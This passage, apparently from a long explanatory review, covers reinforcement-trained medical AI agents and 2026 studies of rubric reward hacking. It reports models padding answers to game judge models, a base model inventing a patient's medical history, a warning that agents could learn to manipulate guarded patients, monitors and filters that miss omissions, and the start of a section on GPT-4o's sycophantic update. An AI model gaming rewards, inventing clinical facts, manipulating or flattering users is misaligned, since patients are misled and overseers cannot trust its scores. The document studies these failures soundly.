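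Oncologists also reviewed 100 of these cases without knowing which agent was which. They found that the trained agent took more focused histories and identified red flags earlier, but the paper gives no figures for these findings. The agent repeatedly asked several questions in one message, as with the woman with swollen lips. The oncologists worried that this could overwhelm someone who has just heard that they may have cancer. Training should have discouraged it, since the simulated patients usually left the second question unanswered.

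### The blinded comparison by clinicians

The strongest evidence comes from a comparison graded by board-certified physicians. Clinicians designed the simulated patients, and both agents used a framework of prompts and tools that experts had tuned for the base model. The physicians read pairs of encounters in random order, without knowing which agent had produced each one. The team excluded three of the 100 pairs because the simulated patient had behaved differently in the two encounters.

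The physicians preferred the trained agent overall in 85 of the remaining 97 cases, or 87.6%. Allowing for chance, the true share is probably between 80% and 93%. Their preference was strongest for completeness of information gathering, at 90.7%. For the safety of the management plan, they preferred the trained agent in 42.3% of cases and the base model in 3.1%, and rated the rest as ties. The physicians had not helped define the training reward, so their preference is good evidence that the agent learned more than how to score well with the judge.

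The physicians' comparison is weaker evidence about safety. They compared two agents and did not count errors, so a tie can mean that both plans were safe or that both had the same fault. They also did not compare either agent with a human doctor. An agent can be safer than its base model in almost every case where the two differ and still make too many dangerous mistakes to be used.

In one published example, a 64-year-old man had trouble speaking twice on the morning of the consultation, and his wife noticed that his face looked odd. These symptoms suggest a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain and a high risk of stroke. The base model asked one set of questions about his symptoms and ended the conversation. Its note listed high blood pressure, diabetes and medicines for both, none of which he had mentioned. The conditions happened to be in his case file, but a clinician reading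 the note could not have known that the model had made them up.

The trained agent took about ten turns, learned that the patient had diabetes and high blood pressure and that his father had died of a stroke, and sent him to an emergency department. The reviewing physician preferred its history but asked whether an agent should keep taking a history in such an emergency. Liévin and colleagues argue that the delay was small. Their reward gives points for a thorough history but has no specific penalty for delaying urgent advice, so training could make such delays longer.

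### Gemini as author, patient, judge and agent

Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the cases, checks them and grades the encounters, while Gemini 3.5 Flash plays the patient and is also the model from which the agent is trained. Because the same model checks and grades, it can miss an error about a drug at both stages and may reward the agent for acting on it. DDXPlus offers some protection against false links between symptoms and diseases, but much less against errors in treatment. Liévin and colleagues warn that, without external checks, the judge and the agent could converge on shared blind spots.

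Judge models may also favour answers from models in their own family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions. Judges placed answers from their own family 1.27 positions closer to the top than judges from other families placed the same answers. The judges' preference for their own answers was almost the same with a rubric (1.22 positions) as without one (1.26).

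The bias varies between judges. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured it on HealthBench as a ratio, with values above 1 meaning that a judge gave too much credit to models from its own family. Ratios for Gemma, Google's family of smaller open models, ranged from 1.02 to 1.22, but one Llama model had a ratio of 0.72, meaning it scored its own family more harshly.

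A Gemini judge's preference for Gemini models probably has little effect on the score difference between the trained agent and its base model, because it would favour both. It matters more for absolute scores and for comparisons with other companies' models. But only the agent was trained against the judge, and if it learned to produce responses the judge favours, the difference would widen.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, found a similar effect in supervised fine-tuning. They trained small models on answers by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then used the same three models as judges. When GPT-4o and Gemini judged the models trained on their answers, each favoured its own student. On average, a student's win rate from its own teacher was 24% to 28% higher, in relative terms, than its mean win rate across both judges. The pairing of GPT-4o and Llama showed almost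 no such bias. The experiment did not use reinforcement learning, so it shows only that a judge's preferences can pass to another model through training.

An appendix to the ResidencyRL paper compares physicians' preferences in 97 cases with scores from judge models, which rated both agents on rubrics written for each case. Where physicians preferred the trained agent, its score was typically 0.61 points higher than the base model's on the five-point scale. In the 12 cases where they did not, its score was still typically 0.31 points higher. Liévin and colleagues attribute this bias to training against similar judges.

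The judges can therefore help identify the cases in which the trained agent did better, but they overstate the improvement. On the full set of 299 cases from which these came, the trained agent gained 0.50 points on the same rubrics, and some of that is probably bias. Scores from other judge models rose by only 0.10 for overall management and 0.07 for safety, and a bias of similar size could account for all of those gains.

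The physicians' comparison avoids the biased judge but still relies on simulated patients. The physicians considered 99 of 100 encounters realistic, but someone who reads only a transcript cannot tell what a real person with the same illness would have left out. All the simulated patients in training were English speakers in the United States, and none came back with a test result or a side effect. No actors or real patients took part in any of the tests, and Liévin and colleagues say that the agent must be tested with both before anyone can know whether its skills carry over to patient care.

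## A trained psychiatric intake agent tested by psychiatrists

Two months after ResidencyRL, many of the same Google researchers reported a study in which people played the patients. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to conduct the first psychiatric interview, which covers the patient's history, a provisional diagnosis and initial plans for care.

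They applied the ResidencyRL method to a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and compared the result with the same model before this training. Both agents had the same instructions, tools and allowance for reasoning, so any systematic difference between them comes from reinforcement learning. The AMIE exams could not isolate this effect. The drawback is that neither psychiatrists nor a larger model conducted interviews for comparison.

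### Patients who hold things back

As in ResidencyRL, the simulated patients reveal some facts only when asked directly, but they also withhold the most sensitive ones until the doctor has earned their trust. Their mood and honesty change during the conversation, depending on how the doctor treats them.

One published test case is Connor Bradley, a 27-year-old software developer whose employer wants psychiatric clearance after he sent "visionary" emails to the executives. If asked, he says he sleeps one or two hours a night and trades with his savings at 3 a.m. He opens up only if the doctor acknowledges his frustration and explains the medical reason for the questions. He then reveals that he started high-dose prednisone for asthma two weeks ago and has chest pressure at rest. The prednisone caused his mania. A doctor who doesn't learn about it could easily diagnose bipolar disorder and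 prescribe lithium, which can build up to toxic levels when taken with his blood pressure medicines.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the diagnoses and recommended treatments for the 48,243 psychiatric training cases, and no clinician reviewed them individually. Schmidgall and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for getting guarded people to talk could learn to manipulate them.

### Sixty cases, each played twice

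For the main test, 32 psychiatrists played the patients in 60 cases over text chat. The same psychiatrist played a given case once for each agent, in random order and at least 48 hours apart, without knowing which agent they were talking to. A difficult case or a psychiatrist who played the patient as quiet therefore affected both agents. Another 15 psychiatrists graded the transcripts, diagnoses and plans against an answer key, also without knowing which agent produced them.

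The team had psychiatrists play the patients because it did not want to expose real patients to an untested system. The role also required clinical judgement, since whoever played Connor had to decide after each message whether the agent had done enough to be told about the prednisone. But psychiatrists know the textbook presentation of mania, and Schmidgall and colleagues acknowledge that the psychiatrists may have played their patients that way.

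The trained agent received the higher total score in 46 of the 60 pairs, or 76.7% (95% confidence interval 64.0% to 86.6%). Items marked "not applicable" counted as zero in these totals, which could have penalised short consultations. When the team averaged only the applicable items, the trained agent still scored higher in 45 pairs.

| Psychiatrists' grades | Trained agent | Base model | Statistically significant |
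|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skills, from 1 to 5 | 3.04 | 2.32 | Yes |
| Appropriate list of possible diagnoses | 68.3% | 33.3% | Yes |
| Comprehensive, appropriate tests | 50.0% | 28.3% | Yes |
| Comprehensive, appropriate treatment | 46.7% | 26.7% | Yes |
| Inappropriate treatment recommended | 11.7% | 20.0% | No |
| Clinical details invented | 1 of 60 | 5 of 60 | No |

The results for tests and treatment are less certain than those for clinical skills and diagnosis. Their p-values are about 0.02, and the team did not correct for the many secondary outcomes it examined. The fall in invented details is encouraging, but there were so few cases that it could be due to chance (p = 0.22).

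The trained agent only just reached "satisfactory", which is 3 on the clinical skills scale. In 32 of the 60 consultations, it left out some or all of the treatment the patient needed. Schmidgall and colleagues suspect that the small model's medical knowledge limited the agent's performance, because the agent learned from its own conversations and received no new medical texts.

The psychiatrists who played the patients saw more good communication habits in the trained agent, such as encouraging the patient to take part (82.0% of the checklist, compared with 65.2%). The ratings they gave on a general patient questionnaire were similar, at 3.01 and 2.79 out of 5. The graders' scores for building a relationship with the patient rose by 0.20 points, and this was the only one of 18 clinical skills that did not improve significantly.

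### Sixty messages against eight

The trained agent sent a median of 60 messages per consultation, compared with 8 for the base model. Some of the gain must come from this difference, because both agents were told to ask one question at a time, and eight messages are too few to cover a patient's symptoms, past illnesses, medicines, family and drinking. The largest improvements were in past medical history (1.21 points) and the review of symptoms across the body (1.10 points), which depend on asking more questions.

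The agent learned, among other things, to keep asking questions, so its longer interviews do not invalidate the comparison. But the study did not test whether the base model could have done as well if told to ask another 50 questions, which a developer would want to know.

Schmidgall and colleagues checked whether the trained agent's lead was larger in the pairs where it had talked for longer. The correlation was weak when psychiatrists scored the transcripts (0.18, confidence interval −0.09 to 0.43). It was 0.41 when the judge model from training graded the same transcripts, so the judge may have given more credit for length than the psychiatrists did.

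This check cannot rule out length as the main cause. Only one psychiatrist graded each transcript, and the two transcripts in a pair always went to different graders, so differences in strictness could hide a real relationship. The correlation would also be weak if the first 20 questions provided most of the benefit and the next 40 added little. A more direct check would use the roughly one quarter of the trained agent's consultations that lasted no more than about 10 messages, close to the base model's usual length. The paper does not report how often the trained agent won those.

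The agent can do better than its base model without such long interviews, at least in simulation. With simulated patients in the same 60 cases, it sent a median of 16 messages, and the judge model still scored it well above the base model.

Training penalised consultations of 30 messages or more, as in ResidencyRL, and the agent learned to keep consultations shorter in simulation. This did not carry over to the tests in which psychiatrists played the patients, where at least half of the consultations ran to 60 messages or more. The reason is unclear, as these tests also used a different chat interface and the team did not separate its effect from that of the human patients.

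The extra questions take up patients' time. If each message takes 30 seconds to read and answer, 60 messages would take half an hour, and the longest consultation, with 165 messages, would take over 80 minutes. The base model would finish in about four minutes. The psychiatrists had reason to finish each interview because they were taking part in a study, but a distressed person might close the chat after 20 messages, before the agent had submitted a diagnosis or a plan.

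### Automated tests and a second judge

The 60 cases came from a larger set for automated testing. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 128 cases to clinicians' specifications, and three psychiatrists from a panel of 54 reviewed each one. The panel rejected one case and approved the other 127, many after revisions. The set includes physical illnesses that look psychiatric, as well as conflicts over consent and involuntary care.

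Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had also supplied the training reward, scored the trained agent 0.706 out of 1 on the clinical rubric and the base model 0.379. It found unsupported statements in 3.1% of the trained agent's consultations and 46.5% of the base model's.

The team then had a model from another company, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, grade the same consultations. On a composite score that includes penalties for safety errors, the trained agent led by 0.270 when Gemini graded and by 0.165, about three fifths as much, when GPT-5.6-Luna did. The lead may have been smaller because training had rewarded the kinds of responses Gemini scores highly, or because GPT-5.6-Luna grades more strictly.

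A consultation whose penalties cancel out all the points it earned still gets a composite score of 0.39. GPT-5.6-Luna gave the trained agent an average of 0.37 for cases in the second-hardest group and 0.40 for those in the hardest. By this judge's count, the agent lost about as many points for its mistakes in difficult cases as it gained for good work.

### Where the judge and the psychiatrists disagreed

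Gemini also graded the 120 consultations in which psychiatrists had played the patients. It rated the trained agent higher in 55 of the 60 pairs, while the psychiatrists did so in 46. In all 14 pairs where the psychiatrists rated the base model higher, Gemini rated the trained agent higher. Some of those 14 results may be due to chance, since a second psychiatrist might have disagreed with the first. Even so, a developer who relied on Gemini's grades would have missed every case in which training seemed to make the agent worse.

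Simulated patients inflated the gain further. With Gemini as the judge in both settings, the trained agent's average lead on the clinical rubric was 0.21 when psychiatrists played the patients and 0.34 when the patients were simulated. The gains in simulation also did not predict where psychiatrists would find gains, with a correlation of only 0.09 across the 60 cases.

Simulated consultations were especially poor at predicting communication scores with human patients. The trained agent scored at least 4 out of 5 for communication in more than half of its simulated consultations, but these scores had almost no relation to its scores when psychiatrists played the patients in the same cases. An agent that wins the trust of a simulated Connor may therefore fail to do so when a psychiatrist plays him. Schmidgall and colleagues conclude that simulated tests can rank models but cannot measure how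 much better one is than another.

### Patients designed to provoke mistakes

To test safety, the team first had experts agree on what could go wrong. It used the Delphi method, in which experts rate a list separately, see a summary of the group's ratings and then rate a revised list. A panel of 16 clinicians, 13 of whom completed the second round, started with risks from five patient-safety frameworks and agreed on 21, including concealed suicidal thoughts, invented symptoms and false claims to be a doctor. A second panel of mental health experts, 14 in the first round and 11 in the second, agreed on 18 skills, such as recognising indirect signs of a crisis and handling a user's romantic attachment to the agent.

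The team generated 256 adversarial cases from the two lists. The experts agreed on the kinds of danger, but the paper does not describe a case-by-case review like the one for the 127 intake cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only grader.

| Error in 256 adversarial cases | Base model | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Contraindicated advice | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Missed red flag | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Under-triage | 30.5% | 12.9% |

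All three reductions are statistically significant. Under-triage fell by more than half here but not in ResidencyRL, even though adversarial cases made up only 2% of the training mix in both. One possible reason is that this base model under-triaged far more patients, so training had more mistakes to correct.

The trained agent still under-triaged 33 patients. It missed a red flag in only 16 cases, so in at least 17 of the 33 it had apparently noticed or asked about the danger but recommended care that was not urgent enough, an error that better questioning would not have prevented.

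The 12.9% under-triage rate is a share of all 256 cases, some of which may not have been emergencies. A patient trying to extract the agent's safety rules, for example, need not be in danger. The paper does not report how many cases were emergencies, but if half were, the agent would have under-triaged about a quarter of the patients in danger. However, the team designed these patients to provoke mistakes, so the failure rate among ordinary patients should be lower.

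### Why a filter cannot catch a missing question

The trained agent left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of the 127 intake cases, down from 96.9% for the base model. This rate may make the agent look worse than it is, because each case has a checklist of 7 to 12 items and missing one is enough to count. An agent with a 91% chance of covering each of ten items, independently of the others, would miss at least one in about 61% of cases. How much an omission matters depends on the item. The diagnosis wouldn't change if the agent failed to ask Connor about his trading, but it would probably be wrong if the agent didn't learn about the prednisone.

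Developers often add an output filter, a program that checks an agent's writing and blocks harmful content. A filter could stop the agent from recommending lithium to Connor, because the drug appears in the plan and his blood pressure medicines may appear in the conversation. But if the agent never gains his trust, he may not mention when he started prednisone or the pressure in his chest. The filter would then have no reason to block anything, because each message would be acceptable and a plan for treating bipolar disorder would follow sensibly from what he had said.

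Schmidgall and colleagues propose safeguards that act on the interview, such as software that could prevent the agent from ending a consultation until it had covered the mandatory topics. This would catch a forgotten question, but it would make the interview even longer, and Connor might still brush off a question about his medicines from a doctor he distrusts.

A second model could also monitor the conversation for red flags that the agent has not followed up, but it would catch only those it can recognise. Google DeepMind's "AI co-clinician", a separate research system, has a planning module that monitors the conversation and keeps the module that talks to the patient within safe limits. In a simulation study, experienced doctors were still better at identifying critical warning signs, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*.

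The third proposal is for a clinician to verify the results. A clinician who reads only the agent's summary has the same problem as the filter, and needs to question the patient again to find what is missing. Clinicians can instead follow the conversation as it happens. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* describes a trial in which they did this while AMIE interviewed 98 patients before their appointments. If the agent sends 60 messages, following the conversation could take a clinician as long as conducting the interview.

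## Rubric rewards that raise scores and worsen answers

Judge models can disagree with experts, as in the psychiatric study, and several studies from 2026 look for the reasons. The studies trained small open models against rubrics and had other judges regrade the answers during training. They used single answers to medical questions instead of whole consultations, which makes the failures easier to trace, and most tested the results on HealthBench.

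### How HealthBench works

OpenAI released HealthBench, the test that Baichuan used for its models, in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health. Doctors wrote criteria for the next reply in each conversation and gave each criterion points, with negative points for things the reply should not do. The judge model checks the reply against one criterion at a time. Each reply's score is the points it earned divided by the total of the positive points, and the overall score is the average over all the conversations.

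HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria, which doctors wrote to apply to many conversations. One of them covers whether a reply states an emergency referral clearly.

To check the judge, OpenAI collected about 61,000 doctors' verdicts on whether particular replies met these consensus criteria. The measure of agreement is an F1 score averaged over the verdicts "met" and "not met", so a judge that always answers "met" scores badly. Guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect agreement scores 1. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), OpenAI's judge, GPT-4.1, scored 0.71, while the average doctor scored 0.65 when compared with other doctors.

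The judge therefore agrees with doctors at least as well as they agree with each other, but that level of agreement is low. Averaging over thousands of conversations removes much of this noise. But OpenAI measured the agreement on a fixed collection of replies, while a model trained against a judge writes new ones, and training reinforces those the judge scores highly.

### From a test to a reward

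*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) traces rubric rewards to Constitutional AI, in which one fixed list of general principles guides a model's training on every topic. Later researchers used a separate rubric for each question, with the share of points an answer earned as the reward. Training needs thousands of rubrics, far more than doctors have time to write, so developers usually have models write them, as Baichuan did for Baichuan-M2.

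RubricHub is a public collection of such model-written rubrics, with around 30 criteria for a typical medical question. Mahmoud and colleagues used its medical questions for training, as did three of the other 2026 studies. A weakness in RubricHub would affect all four, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent studies.

### A weak judge and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues first compared possible judges with a panel of three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria. GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run, agreed on 92.1%. The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter model twice on the same medical questions, using a different one of these two judges to supply the reward each time.

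Every 25 training steps, the team took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the rise under GPT-4o-mini was about the same when the team trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

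These shares cover only new credits, so they do not mean that the judge was wrong about 65% of all criteria. They also rise partly because a model that has stopped improving earns few genuine new credits, so mistaken ones make up more of the total.

HealthBench scores confirm that the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader stopped improving. Its score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then slipped to 27.7 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's grades kept rising. The paper reports that the model lost 25% of its gain, but the scores in the paper's table imply 19%. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader reached 31.9 and stayed close to that.

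Training also widened the gap between the judges. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of the criteria and GPT-OSS-120B 4.8%, about a twofold difference. Over all of training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B. Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever earns points, including answers a judge wrongly credits, so an error rate measured before training can be far lower than the rate during training.

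The team used GPT-5.4 to describe why the judge had gone wrong in each of 53,447 cases, then sorted the descriptions into three kinds. The examples below are invented, using the woman whose blood pressure pill made her lips swell:

| Judging error | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0% | Tells her to stop lisinopril and go to an emergency department | Tells her to stop lisinopril |
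| Reading in something unstated | 34.6% | Warns that the swelling can spread to her airway | Sends her to an emergency department without saying why |
| Accepting something similar | 29.4% | Names lisinopril as the cause | Says that some medicines can cause swelling |

The proportions were nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. A stronger judge makes the same kinds of mistakes, but less often. The first kind is the most worrying for safety, because a patient who hears only half the instruction may stay at home.

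### Why judges without a rubric preferred the base model

Better judging did not fully solve the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the base model's answers with those of the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% without it.

The trained model's completeness score rose by 1.07 points on a scale from 1 to 7, but its scores fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more claims, including more false ones.

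Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is what the rubrics reward. In a sample of 500 questions, 90.2% of the rubric weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. This imbalance is natural, since a rubric writer can list facts that belong in an answer but not every way it might mislead. During training, the model met more of the criteria for including things (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content.

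The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider. The model met 25.6% of these criteria before training and 60.4% afterwards, but the panel's safety rating fell slightly, from 5.76 to 5.61, so counting disclaimers would have been a misleading way to measure safety.

The result without a rubric is not entirely neutral, however. The judges had instructions to count false claims and to mark down an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong, which likely made them dislike long answers. The preference for the base model was also much weaker on HealthBench, where doctors wrote the rubrics and 22.5% of the weight is for things an answer should avoid. On that benchmark, the panel preferred the base model on 407 of the 718 questions that had a clear winner both with and without the rubric.

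### The feverish baby

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to how developers combine the criteria. The usual method, like Baichuan-M2's formula, adds up the points, so an answer can make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting easy ones.

The experiment used Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and tested it on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage uses the criteria written for each conversation, while appropriateness uses the doctors' consensus criteria, which were not used in training. After training on summed rubric points, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

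In one test conversation, the user writes only "My baby has a fever." The urgency depends on facts the user has not given, above all the baby's age, since doctors treat a fever in a newborn as an emergency. Under the two doctors' criteria that apply, the reply should recommend care with suitable urgency, without burying the referral in text, and should either ask for the missing facts or explain what to do in each likely situation. The trained model wrote 10,890 characters, roughly 1,800 words, and failed both criteria. A long answer earns points for covering many possibilities, but a worried parent may not find the most important advice in it.

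Appropriateness fell under all three judges, but the size of the fall depends heavily on the judge. The main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, measured a fall of 28 points, compared with 19 for GPT-5.6-Luna and only 8 for a judge from the same family as the training judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with doctors is 0.62, slightly below the average doctor's 0.65. Its agreement is lowest on whether the complexity of a response suits the user (0.45, compared with 0.57 for doctors).

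### Explanations the experiment tested

The choice of judge cannot explain the fall, since judges from different model families ranked the training methods in nearly the same order. The rubric's weights cannot explain it either, because appropriateness was no better, at 25.3, when the researchers tripled the weight of the critical criteria and removed the weight from duplicates.

A KL penalty restored appropriateness, but mainly by preventing the model from learning. At the strongest setting, appropriateness recovered to 49.3, but coverage fell back to 28.4, less than two points above the base model. Weaker settings reduced coverage without changing appropriateness.

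The paper also rejects length as the cause, because halving the limit on answer length made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness only from 26.0 to 27.1. This test is less conclusive than the paper suggests, since the shortened answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the base model's 3,000. In the same experiments, every reinforcement-trained variant averaging fewer than 5,000 characters scored above 45. Moderate shortening evidently doesn't help, but shortening answers to the base model's length might.

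The training questions did not cause the problem either. RubricHub comes with example answers, each the best of six by rubric score. Supervised fine-tuning on these raised appropriateness to 66.3, well above the base model, and did about as well on HealthBench coverage as the best reinforcement learning method. It also lowered the model's score on a medical exam by 5.7 points. Still, a developer who wanted better medical answers from this model would have been wise to skip reinforcement learning.

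The most direct evidence about the reward comes from an experiment that required no training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how each edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while recommending an unnecessary high-risk test barely changed it. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, about as much as rewording an answer without changing its meaning could raise it. An answer could therefore score higher after losing its key recommendation if it also named one more relevant item.

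### Ten criteria, added up or grouped

For example, suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is telling the patient to go to an emergency department. Answer A gives this referral and meets four other criteria. Answer B omits the referral but meets the other nine.

Adding up the points gives A 0.5 and B 0.9. GRPO would reinforce B, although only A sends the patient to hospital.

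The remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is to put criteria into groups that earn their points only if the answer meets every criterion in the group. Put the five criteria that A meets in one group and the other five in a second:

| | First group (with the referral) | Second group | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | All five met: 0.5 | None met: 0 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | Referral missing: 0 | All five met: 0.5 | 0.5 |

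Grouping removes B's lead but does not put A ahead. If these were the only two attempts, GRPO would learn nothing from them.

A failure clause can break the tie. This is a sentence in a group's description that names a condition under which the whole group fails, whatever else the answer contains. Suppose the second group covers care at home and fails if the advice could delay emergency treatment. Answer B explains how to manage at home and never mentions the hospital, so it fails this group too. B now scores 0 and A still scores 0.5. The same clause in the first group would change nothing, because B already earns no points there.

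Grouping also gives the model little reward for scattered easy points and much more for completing a group. Take five criteria worth 0.5 in total. When their points are added separately, meeting each criterion earns 0.1. When they are grouped, a criterion earns points only if the answer also meets the other four. If the model meets each of those half the time, independently, meeting the fifth adds 0.5 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.03, on average. If it meets each of them 95% of the time, meeting the fifth adds about 0.41.

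The result depends on how the criteria are grouped. If the referral shared a group with even one criterion that A misses, and the second group contained one that A meets, A would fail both groups and score 0, while B would still score 0.5. In the paper, a language model makes the groups, and an automatic check confirms only that each criterion belongs to exactly one group.

One published rubric, for a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, illustrates the risk. The model turned the original 32 criteria into four groups, with weights of 59 for recognising the emergency, 118 for possible causes, 36 for tests and 20 for clear communication. An answer that fails the emergency group completely can still earn 75% of the points. An answer also fails that group if it doesn't tell the patient not to eat or drink, so one that sends the patient straight to hospital could lose all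 59 points for this omission.

### What grouping recovered

The averages below come from three training runs for each reward:

| Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Points added up | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Criteria grouped, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Groups rewritten, with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
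| One overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Rewritten groups and a small KL penalty | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

Grouping with failure clauses recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost, or 38%. Removing the clauses lowered the score by 2.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance with three runs. Having the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall score did as well as grouping and is much simpler. So the gain seems to come from no longer scoring each criterion separately, and the all-or-nothing rule may be unnecessary.

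Grouping still left appropriateness far below the base model's. Points from one group can still make up for points missed in another, and answers remained three times as long as before training. The paper calls this a trade-off, since the base model's cautious answers met few of the detailed criteria. Combining grouping with a small KL penalty looks like the best compromise in the table. It kept about half of the gain in coverage and lost only six points of appropriateness.

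The explanation from Mahmoud and colleagues probably accounts for some of what remains. When the researchers added a criterion requiring the answer to stay on the question and suit the person asking, appropriateness rose to 43.1 with grouping and to 34.2 without it. They do not count this criterion as part of their method because it is close to what the test measures, but the result suggests that missing criteria and adding up points both do harm.

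### Dropout, precision and early stopping

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step. A model that opens every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy "well-organised" earns nothing for the summary when that criterion is left out. They score all attempts at the same question with the same shortened rubric, so the scores remain comparable. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much as the training judge, graded the models on HealthBench's 1,000 hardest conversations.

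An 8-billion-parameter model trained without dropout peaked at 31.2 and averaged 28.2 late in training. Dropping about half of the criteria gave a peak of 31.5 and a late average of 30.1. Dropout therefore slowed the decline but hardly changed the best result, so a developer who could afford the stronger judge could instead stop training near the peak. Dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none.

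Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, penalise padding directly. Their reward combines recall, the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets, with precision, the share of its sentences that are both necessary and correct. In its simplest form it is

reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A judge model matches sentences with the rubric's criteria to decide which are necessary. Each criterion has one unit of credit to divide among the sentences that address it, so three sentences making the same point get a third each. Sentences with too little credit count as unnecessary. This discourages repetition, but a warning about a danger missing from the rubric can also count against the answer.

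With the ordinary rubric reward, answers averaged 9,195 characters, and GPT-5.4 preferred them to the base model's in only 3.1% of comparisons. With the precision reward, answers averaged 3,533 characters and won 68.0% of comparisons, while recall fell only from 35.7 to 32.5. (The abstract gives 10.6% instead of 3.1%, but the results report 10.6% for a different method.) GPT-5.4 followed the same instructions as Mahmoud and colleagues' panel. Those instructions favour concise and accurate answers, so the test measures much the same things as the precision reward. With different instructions, the precision-trained model still won 84.8% of comparisons.

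Another approach is to detect when training has started to go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap was smallest at step 250, when the panel's score peaked, whereas GPT-4o-mini's score gave no sign that training should stop.

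Detection is easier to study when researchers know what the flaw is. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a model a bonus of 0.5 whenever its answer had a chosen irrelevant feature. Ordinary training on HealthBench raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but the score ended at 36.1 with a bonus for praising its own answer and at 43.2 with a bonus for phrases of blessing. The model learned to add a feature sooner when that feature already tended to appear in good answers, which would make such a flaw harder to notice early in training.

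The tests use different measures, so the figures below show what each remedy recovered but cannot rank the remedies:

| Remedy | Measure | Ordinary rubric reward | With the remedy | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with failure clauses | Appropriateness | 26.0 | 36.8 | 54.1 before training |
| Rubric dropout | Late score on hard HealthBench conversations | 28.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 at the peak without dropout |
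| Precision reward | Comparisons won against the base model | 3.1% | 68.0% | 50% would be level |
| Stopping at step 250 | HealthBench score | 27.7 at step 450 | 29.1 | 29.3 at the peak |

Language models did the grading in every row, and no clinician checked whether the trained models' answers had become safer. The precision reward produced the most impressive result. It was the only one of the four rewards that clearly beat the untrained model on a measure where ordinary training had lowered the score.

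But padding and omission are different faults. If dropout removes five of the ten criteria at random, A beats B in only one of the 252 possible draws, when the five criteria left are exactly those A meets. The precision reward puts A ahead if B is padded. With 80% of A's sentences useful and 30% of B's, A scores 0.62 and B 0.45. If B is as concise as A, however, B wins by 0.85 to 0.62, though B still doesn't tell the patient about the emergency department. A large penalty for the missing referral, like those in ResidencyRL, would put A ahead in both cases, provided that the case file lists the danger and the judge detects the omission.

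## User approval as a reward: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers of a popular assistant can train it on its users' reactions, which cost nothing to collect, as well as on feedback from doctors and judge models. OpenAI used such reactions in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT is a general assistant, but many people ask it about their health. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

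### What OpenAI changed and what its tests showed

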